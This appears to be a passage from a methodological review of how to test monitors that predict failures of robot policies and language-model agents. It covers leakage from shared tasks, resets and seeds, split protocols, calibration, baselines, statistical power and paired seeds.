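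Leakage can also change which monitor scores best without changing the main conclusion. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, looked for the step at which a language model's attempt at a mathematics problem becomes unrecoverable. To find it, they restarted the model from points along the attempt and checked whether any continuation reached the right answer. They trained one probe on the success rates of these continuations and another only on whether the final answer was correct.

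The first probe found the step more often than the second over all 818 reference attempts, but it had trained on about two thirds of them. Each repetition had 205 to 242 attempts at problems the first probe had not trained on. On these, its lead was clear in only one of five repetitions when the probes were given only activations, and in none when they were also given statistics about the next token. The lead was less clear partly because these test sets were smaller. Neither probe beat a rule that guessed the step from the attempt's length, even when the first probe had trained on most of the test attempts.

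### Holding out the wrong unit

A strict split removes leakage only if it groups the data by whatever determines the label. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a split that completely failed to do this. The project aimed to classify patients' messages by urgency, mainly in the Rwandan language Kinyarwanda. For its first data set, a program expanded 184 symptom phrases into a million messages by adding greetings, times and closing lines. Each message had the same urgency label as the phrase it was built from.

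One of the project's splits held out whole families of phrases for testing, and no test message matched a training message word for word. But different families shared phrases, so all 114,321 test messages contained a phrase that also occurred in the training data. A field in a file stored with the split had recorded this overlap from the beginning, but nobody read it. Bayizere does not compare scores under this split with those under a correct one, so the example does not show how much the leak raised scores.

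In the second data set, many symptoms had one phrase for the patient and another for a relative. The two phrases had the same label but often shared few words. According to the project's notes, grouping by similar wording separated them for 60 of 61 symptoms, although no surviving script reproduces that count. Bayizere fixed the problem by using the authors' own list of which phrases described which symptom.

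For robots, a list of task numbers may be just as inadequate for splitting the data strictly, because two instructions can share a stored scene and the run files may not record which instructions do.

Holding out an entire data set may not be enough either. Zhao fitted the failure predictor on five data sets and tested it on the sixth. As a control, Zhao replaced the real links between each step and the earlier steps it relied on with false ones, keeping the number of links the same. The real links had their largest advantage over the false ones on SWE-Gym, which contains coding runs. But the fitting data still included two other data sets of coding runs, and when Zhao removed them, the false links did better. A test of whether a predictor works on a new kind of work therefore needs to hold out all data of that kind.

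### What sets the size

When the same data are split more strictly, some scores rise, while others fall by anywhere from almost nothing to 23 points of accuracy. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the causes, but the formula s(c − a) helps to sort the results.

The share s depends on how often each group repeats. If a group has m runs and a random split puts a fraction v of all runs in the test data, the chance that a test run has at least one relative in the fitting data is about

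s = 1 − v^(m − 1)

With v = 0.2, the chance that a test run has a relative in the fitting data is 0 for one run per group, 0.80 for two and 0.99 for four. Subhnil and colleagues split their main probe's data by problem. They have four attempts at nearly every problem, so a random split with v = 0.2 would have left almost every test attempt with a relative in the fitting data. In the OpenHands collection, only 26 of 574 tasks have a second run, and grouping by task hardly changed the result.

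A related run helps prediction more when runs in the same group tend to have the same outcome. Thirty of the 35 SWE-agent tasks in Zhao's sample failed every time, so identifying one of those tasks was almost enough to predict failure. In tau-bench, the runs of a task come from different models, whose outcomes should agree less often. That may explain why more of the gain on tau-bench remained under the stricter split, although the two collections also differ in their tasks and failure rates.

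Shared groups can inflate a monitor's score only if the monitor can also store what it learns about each group. With 2,048 weights, the preference probe could probably fit its 1,000 examples exactly, but a probe of that size generally couldn't fit 32,000 pairs exactly. Even a small monitor can have an inflated score. Zhao's had eight inputs, several of them redundant, and still lost its whole gain on the SWE-agent runs under the stricter split. When only five tasks contain successes, a rough difference in run length or file use may be enough to identify them.

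Finally, a loose split inflates scores only if the input reveals which group an example belongs to. Two replies to the same request share most of their text, so the preference probes had inputs that were very easy to match. Eight components out of 5,000 carry much less information about which simulation run they came from, and accuracy with randomly chosen components was only 0.002 to 0.003 higher under the loose split, even though accuracies near 0.36 left plenty of room for a larger gain.

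Since c cannot exceed 1, the inflation cannot exceed s(1 − a), so leakage can add the most to the scores of monitors that have learned least about failure. A monitor that is right 94% of the time on new groups can gain at most six percentage points from leakage, while one that is right half the time can gain up to fifty.

Kirin cites Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, for the point that shared source items commonly inflate results across the sciences that use machine learning. A survey of affected papers can show how widespread the problem is, but it cannot give a standard amount to subtract from a new score. Two of the probes above had the same fault in the same data set, and correcting it lowered one score by 23 points and raised the other by 33.

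### Robot monitors

Mahato and Ren, *SAFE*, Yang and colleagues, and Podolinsky and colleagues do not report scores for the same runs under both shared and disjoint resets. Their published scores therefore do not measure how much shared resets inflate measured accuracy, and the figures from coding agents and language models cannot be used instead.

In the OpenVLA study by Mahato and Ren, every test run has a relative in the fitting data, so s = 1. The study does not give a value for a, the probe's performance on new resets.

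*SAFE* probably has only one run per stored state on LIBERO-10. If so, splitting its runs by reset would change nothing, just as splitting by task changed nothing for SWE-Gym, and the unchanged score would not show that the monitor ignores resets.

The data of Yang and colleagues fall between these cases, since about two thirds of their test runs may share a start with a fitting run. If their resets were like those in the earlier invented example, where one stored run predicts the next outcome correctly 82% of the time, the overlap would add about 21 points of accuracy (2/3 × (0.82 − 0.50)) to a monitor with no other information. A monitor that already detects real signs of failure would gain less, since the stored outcome would often duplicate those signs.

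## A test protocol for each kind of claim

A score supports a claim only if the test runs are new in the way claimed. The table lists six claims about a monitor, the test requirements for each, and the unit to resample to get an interval.

| Claim | What the test requires | Unit to resample |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor separates failing from non-failing cases in the recorded data | A stated split, which may share tasks, resets and seeds | Whole run |
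| It predicts failure in new runs from known resets | New runs from those resets, with fresh policy sampling | Run, within each reset |
| It predicts failure from new resets of known tasks | Starting states that played no part in fitting, tuning or calibration | Reset |
| It predicts failure on new tasks | No runs of the test tasks in fitting, tuning or calibration | Task |
| It predicts failure under new disturbances | A kind of disturbance absent from fitting, applied to new resets | Reset for one named disturbance, kind of disturbance for a general claim |
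| It detects this run's failure beyond task and reset difficulty | Several runs from each test reset, compared only with one another | Reset |

Some of these tests can use the same data. Comparing runs from the same reset changes only which pairs are scored, so an analyst who records several runs per reset can add this comparison to any of the prediction tests. Holding out a task also holds out its resets. It is better to test new tasks and new disturbances separately before combining them, because if the score is low when both are new, the analyst can't tell which change caused it.

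Changing the seed does not hold out any resets if the trials load the same stored states. *MiniWAM* (2026) describes a LIBERO evaluation in which trial i loads the task's i-th stored state and uses the seed 42 + i. Changing the base seed from 42 to 142 would give the policy new random numbers but the same fifty starting states. If the policy samples its actions, this would be a fair test on new runs from known resets, but it would not test new resets. Mahato and Ren would accept a split by reset or by seed, but only a split by reset would work in their own setup, because their code picks the stored state by task and run number.

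### From the intended use to one final test

The order of the steps matters, because no later correction can undo a choice that someone made after seeing the test results.

1. Name the use. Write down the tasks, the range of starting states, the disturbances, the version of the policy, and the point in the run at which the monitor must give its score.
2. List everything that two cases could share: the task, the scene file, the stored state, the environment seed, the policy-sampling seed, the disturbance and its random numbers, and, on a real robot, the recording session.
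3. Assign whole groups to fitting, calibration and testing before computing anything from the data, including the averages used to scale the activations.
4. Count the groups that appear on more than one side of the split. The count must be zero for every source that the claim says is new.
5. Choose the layer, the warning window and all other settings inside the fitting data.
6. Set the alarm threshold on successful runs that played no part in fitting or tuning.
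7. Freeze the monitor, run the test once, and report every result that the plan named.

Counting groups requires an identifier for each starting state that does not depend on its assigned number. *Quantization for Action, Execution for Deployment* (2026), a study of robot policies on LIBERO's ten long tasks, computes a hash, or short fingerprint, from the task definition, the version of the scene files, and the complete initial state of the robot and objects. The hash leaves out the record's number, the time and the execution seed, so a copy under a new number gets the same hash. The study sampled 6,144 states for calibration, 12,288 for development and 24,576 for the final test, and found no hash in more than one of these sets.

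A hash detects only exact copies. Moving a bowl by a tenth of a millimetre changes the hash completely, and the LIBERO-Object tasks whose target never moves would pass the check because the basket moves. Analysts should therefore also report, for each object, how far each test state is from the nearest fitting state.

A monitor's settings should be chosen using the same kind of split as the final test. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used cross-validation within each training fold to choose the strength of their probes' regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and kept all runs of a task together in those inner splits too. If an analyst tunes a monitor on new runs of familiar tasks and then tests it on new tasks, the tuning may favour settings that help the monitor recognise tasks.

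Calibration runs must match deployment in both the tasks and the way the monitor acts. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a VLA's actions change when the instruction is reworded, and set a threshold meant to flag 10% of the steps at which the policy replans. On a different LIBERO suite from the one used to set it, the threshold flagged 39%. Within a suite, it flagged 15.6% on ordinary runs but 33.3% when high scores made the controller replan more often, because the extra measurements came from the states that scored high. A threshold calibrated on runs where the monitor doesn't intervene may therefore have a different false-alarm rate once alarms change what the robot does.

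### Dividing 500 resets

LIBERO-10, for example, has ten tasks with fifty distinct resets each. The analyst holds out three tasks at random and splits the resets of each remaining task into groups of 30, 10 and 10.

| Part | Tasks | Resets per task | Resets in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting and tuning | 7 | 30 | 210 |
| Calibration | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| Test on new resets of known tasks | 7 | 10 | 70 |
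| Test on new tasks | 3 | 50 | 150 |

For the claim about new resets, the analyst tunes the monitor by dividing the 210 fitting resets into five folds of 42. For the claim about new tasks, each fold is a whole task, so the analyst trains the monitor on six tasks and checks it on the seventh. The two procedures may lead to different settings. If they do, the analyst has two monitors and should state which one each score belongs to.

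The calibration part supplies one run per reset, and only successful runs count. At the 57% success rate that Mahato and Ren saw on clean images, 70 resets yield about 40 successes, so the lowest possible false-alarm limit is 1/41, or 2.4%. The limit applies only to new resets of the seven known tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues divide their data in nearly the same way, but by run instead of by reset. The two methods are equivalent if every reset has one run.

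A further 210 runs, one from each fitting reset with fresh policy sampling, would test the monitor on known resets. The score on these runs minus the score on the 70 new resets would estimate how much fitting on a reset raises the monitor's score on later runs from it. No robot study discussed above has reported this difference. Both tests use the same tasks, policy and monitor, so only the choice of resets and chance differ.

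Three tasks are too few to represent new tasks in general. The analyst can repeat the whole procedure, holding out three, three and then four tasks, so that each of the ten serves once as a new task. The monitor must be refitted and recalibrated each time, but no new robot runs are needed if every reset already has enough runs.

Mahato and Ren describe a held-out protocol in a column next to what they actually did. Their protocol agrees with this design on most points.

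| Aspect | Mahato and Ren's held-out column | The design above |
|---|---|---|
| Split | Disjoint resets, with separate tests for seeds, tasks and visual shifts | The same, with a count of states that cross the split |
| Layers | A sweep over all 32, declared in advance | The same sweep, with the choice made inside the fitting data |
| Failure times | Checked events and one fixed warning window, with other windows as a sensitivity test | The same |
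| Visual shifts | Strength chosen on calibration data, with both outcomes present in the test | The same |
| Uncertainty | Resampling of whole runs, with summaries by task and seed | Resampling of resets or tasks |

The rule on visual shifts would have prevented the colour-shift test that produced no failures, which left no way to compute an AUROC. Resampling whole runs is enough only when each reset has one run.

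Sweeping all 32 layers helps show where the signal appears, but reporting the best layer's score on the test data would bring back the selection problem. Suppose that no layer carries any signal and the test has 30 failures and 40 successes, as the 70 known-task resets would give with one run each. Each layer's AUROC then has a standard deviation of about 0.07 around 0.5. If the errors were independent across layers, the best of the 32 would score about 0.64 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the best score would be closer to 0.5.

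### Baselines and controls

A clean split prevents the monitor from reusing past outcomes, but a high score may still reflect difficulty or elapsed time. Baselines that never observe the run's behaviour show how much of the score these factors could explain. For claims about known tasks, one baseline is each task's failure rate in the fitting data. For known resets, the baseline is the record of earlier outcomes from each reset. For new resets or tasks, it is a model given only the instruction and the first camera image.

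Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use such a baseline on the LiveClawBench runs. A predictor that used only the outcomes of other runs by the same model on the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894. A monitor that read only the current run had 0.726, and a combination of the two had 0.923. Adding the monitor therefore raised the AUROC by 0.029 over the baseline and hardly changed the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Someone who saw only the 0.726 might have expected a much larger improvement.

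A failure predictor should also be compared with a baseline that uses only elapsed time. In the same study, a baseline with three measures of length (the position in tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns) had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best activation probe after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, its AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, close to chance. Its pooled advantage therefore came from differences between tasks, even though its inputs did not describe the task.

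In robot tasks, elapsed time can almost completely reveal whether a run failed. Li and colleagues recorded 500 runs of OpenVLA-OFT on a version of LIBERO-Spatial with an extra mug on the table, and 51 of them failed. The number of times the policy replanned over the whole run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.999. They then scored four real detectors on only the first five replanning steps and got AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60.

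Li and colleagues also compare runs at each step using a risk set, so the comparison at step t includes only runs still going at that step. From the first replanning step to the seventh, the disagreement between actions for reworded instructions had an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62, and the other detectors were at chance. Around the twelfth step, two of the others reached 0.70 to 0.79. By then only 85 to 175 runs were left, and most of the successes among them were slow, so the later scores apply to a different population. A risk set removes the advantage of knowing the final length, but the analyst should still publish how many failures and successes remain at each step.

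To test for a signal within resets, the analyst shuffles the outcomes among the runs of each reset, which preserves its number of failures, and recomputes the frozen monitor's within-reset AUROC. Repeating this thousands of times shows the range of scores expected by chance. For a second control, the analyst shuffles the labels within each reset of the fitting data and refits the monitor. The refitted monitor can learn which resets are hard but not which runs failed, so its pooled score on the real test labels estimates how high this kind of monitor can score from difficulty alone. This control requires several runs per fitting reset, because shuffling can't change the label of a single run.

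A bug can produce a score near chance, so such a score also needs a control. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave their probes a feature that encoded the outcome and got an AUROC of 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels gave scores near 0.5. The low scores from real activations were therefore not due to a broken procedure.

Within-task AUROC, which the earlier sections used mainly for language models, is also useful for robots as an intermediate score between pooled and within-reset AUROC. If a monitor scores 0.80 pooled, 0.70 within tasks and 0.52 within resets, it is mostly ranking runs by the difficulty of their tasks and resets. Each score compares a different set of pairs of failed and successful runs, so the analyst should publish the number of pairs used for each.

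Whether an effect is distinguishable from zero can depend on the resampling unit. Li and colleagues tested a rule that compared several rewordings of an instruction and picked the one whose action the policy was most confident in. The rule raised success by 10 points over using a single rewording. Resampling individual runs gave an interval of 3.2 to 16.8 points, but resampling the ten tasks, and then runs within them, gave −1.6 to 22.0. The wider interval, which includes zero, is the relevant one for claims about similar tasks in general.

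### The smallest signal a test can detect

A within-reset score near 0.5 may mean that the monitor detects nothing, or that the test had too few useful pairs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula that helps to distinguish these cases. Let reset u have P_u failed runs and N_u successful ones. If the monitor has no signal and its scores do not tie, the number of correctly ranked pairs in that reset has variance P_uN_u(P_u + N_u + 1)/12. The resets are independent, so their variances add up, and dividing by the total number of pairs gives the standard deviation of the within-reset AUROC:

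σ = √[Σ P_uN_u(P_u + N_u + 1)/12] / Σ P_uN_u

With 100 resets, each with five failures and five successes, every reset supplies 25 pairs, for a total of 2,500. The sum under the root is 100 × 25 × 11/12 = 2,292, so σ = √2,292 / 2,500 = 0.019. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.80σ, or 0.554 here, where 2.80 is the sum of the normal quantiles 1.96 and 0.84.

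Real resets are rarely so evenly balanced. In the earlier hypothetical case, where every reset fails either 90% or 10% of the time, ten runs of a reset give 8.1 pairs on average. With 100 resets, there are about 810 pairs, σ rises to 0.034, and the smallest detectable AUROC is 0.594. In the worked design, the smallest detectable AUROC would be about 0.61 for the 70 new resets of known tasks and about 0.58 for the 150 resets of new tasks.

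The calculation covers only random variation between test runs for one frozen monitor. It leaves out variation from refitting the monitor and from the choice of tasks, so a result on three new tasks is less certain than 0.58 suggests. A test with few failures can also be inconclusive. On the standard LIBERO-Spatial suite, Li and colleagues had only 14 failures in 500 runs, and all their length-controlled intervals included 0.5. They considered this too little data to tell whether the detectors work.

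### Leaks that new seeds do not remove

A test with new tasks, new resets and new random numbers can still use information that the monitor would not have when it raises an alarm. A common mistake is to place the checkpoint at a fraction of the run's final length, which nobody knows until the run ends. The monitor then receives more text from long runs, and if those fail more often, the amount of text alone predicts the outcome.

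Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect with their reconstruction of Automata. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the final length, 0.566 at a fixed turn that gave it about the same amount of each run to read, and 0.571 at a fixed number of tokens. Final length alone scored 0.614. Most of the advantage at the 25% checkpoint therefore probably came from the leaked length, which fixed checkpoints don't reveal.

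Scoring each run by its highest value also leaks the run's length into the score. Suppose a monitor outputs noise, independent at each step, and a failed run lasts 520 steps while a successful one lasts 260. The highest of the 780 values is equally likely to fall on any step, so it falls in the failed run with probability 520/780, giving an AUROC of 0.67 with no signal. Real scores change slowly from step to step, which shrinks the effect, but a new seed would not remove it. To avoid the leak, the analyst can take the maximum over the same fixed number of steps in every run, or score the running maximum at each step within a risk set.

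An operator may still want to know how many failures the monitor catches over a whole run. Reporting that number is reasonable if it is compared with the number a simple timer catches. A run still going at step 500 of a 520-step limit will usually fail, so a timer could also raise a correct alarm at that point.

Test labels can also leak through the choice of checkpoint. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) studied detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules with an abnormal structure. Some published code keeps the training checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test data. Across 12 detectors and nine data sets, this raised the average AUROC by 0.051 compared with using the final checkpoint.

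Part of such a gain could be real, because some checkpoints are better than others. Lu and Yan separated the real part from the effect of selection by choosing the checkpoint on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other. On eight of the data sets, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 0.029 AUROC on the scoring half. Choosing the checkpoint on the same half used for scoring added another 0.036, slightly more than half of the total gain. When they shuffled the test labels so that no checkpoint had any real predictive ability, picking the best one still raised AUROC by 0.038.

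Eight of the 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. Their figures for the resulting gain should not be subtracted from a robot monitor's score, because the gain depends on the number of candidates and the noise in the test. But the same rule applies when someone trains a monitor with five seeds and publishes the best result. A report should give the average over all five seeds or the result for the seed chosen using the fitting data.

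### When to share seeds

Sharing tasks, resets or seeds between fitting and test data inflates measured accuracy, but sharing them helps when an experiment compares two policies or conditions. If policy A starts from easier resets than policy B, the difference in their success rates partly reflects luck. Starting both from the same resets removes that part of the difference. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

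Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, states the gain exactly. With n seeds per policy,

Var(paired difference) = Var(independent difference) − (2/n) × Cov(A, B)

where Cov(A, B) is the covariance of the two policies' results on the same seed. If the results have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, pairing is worth as much as running 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs. Sharma tested this in a simulated economy, with and without a basic income, using 22 seeds. For one training objective, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

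Two policies' outcomes on the same robot resets should often be positively correlated, because an awkward layout is hard for many policies. In the invented example, the task and reset account for 64% of the variance in outcomes. If the same resets are hard for both policies, ρ is 0.64 with one run per reset, and pairing gives the same precision as 2.8 times as many unpaired runs. This assumption can be badly wrong, because π0.5 failed every time on some layouts where OpenVLA-OFT almost always succeeded.

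Krishnamachari recommends sharing only the randomness that comes from outside the systems under comparison, which for robots means the object positions and the camera disturbance. Each policy should draw its action noise from a separate generator. If both policies use one generator that also places objects or draws disturbances, a policy that draws more random numbers changes every later draw, and the two runs no longer have the same conditions.

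Mahato and Ren's matched resets were therefore right for comparing success on clean and occluded images. To also test a monitor on new resets, they would have to keep all conditions of a reset on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. If the clean run from state 12 is in the fitting data, the occluded run from that state cannot be in the test data. But two monitors should be scored on the same test runs, and the interval should describe the difference between their scores.

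A drawback of pairing is that teams may adapt their robots to shared scenes they know in advance. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*. In their proposed benchmark, a random generator fills a household shelf with doors, drawers and objects, and any laboratory can rebuild a scene from its seed. As a compromise, they propose sharing only a fraction of the seeds and drawing the rest at test time.

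Their planning formula gives the number of resets needed to detect a 10-point difference between two policies in the invented case. With one run per scene, a 5% significance level and 80% power, each policy needs about 392 resets if none are shared, about 267 if half are shared, and about 141 if all are shared.

### The cost of new resets

Researchers can test claims about new resets and new tasks by changing which runs they do without adding to their number, so these tests are more practical than researchers may expect, even on real robots. Because of the design effect, using different resets also estimates a policy's success rate more precisely than repeating the same ones. In the invented case, the standard error of 500 runs is 5.8 points with 50 resets and 2.2 points with 500 resets.

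Simulators can supply the new resets. *HINT-WAM* (2026) sampled 20 random placements for each of 90 LIBERO tasks, all different from the stored test states. Its policy succeeded in 80.9% of these 1,800 runs, compared with 78.9% on the stored states. The new placements were therefore no harder for the policy, and a study that uses them does not have to divide fifty stored states among fitting, calibration and testing. On a physical robot, putting objects in a new random position may take less care than restoring an old one exactly. Sharing some scenes helps most with setups that take longer to rebuild, such as a shelf full of doors and drawers.

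Comparing runs from the same reset takes more computing time. In the worked design, ten runs from each of the 220 test resets and one from each of the other 280 make 2,480 runs. At six actions per second, OpenVLA would need about 60 hours if every run lasted the full 520 steps, plus simulator time. OpenVLA would also have to sample its actions.

Running fewer repeats per reset saves much of that time. If every reset fails half the time, 1,000 runs give a σ of about 0.020 when divided into 100 resets of ten, 0.022 when divided into 200 resets of five, and 0.032 when divided into 500 resets of two. For the same total, five runs per reset are therefore nearly as informative as ten, and they cover twice as many starting states. Using five would reduce the worked design to 1,380 runs, or about 33 hours, but the smallest detectable score would rise because the number of test resets stays the same.

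A laboratory with a few hundred runs on a real robot arm can use a different reset for each run and claim that its monitor predicts failures on new resets. It couldn't claim that the monitor detects anything beyond how difficult each reset is.
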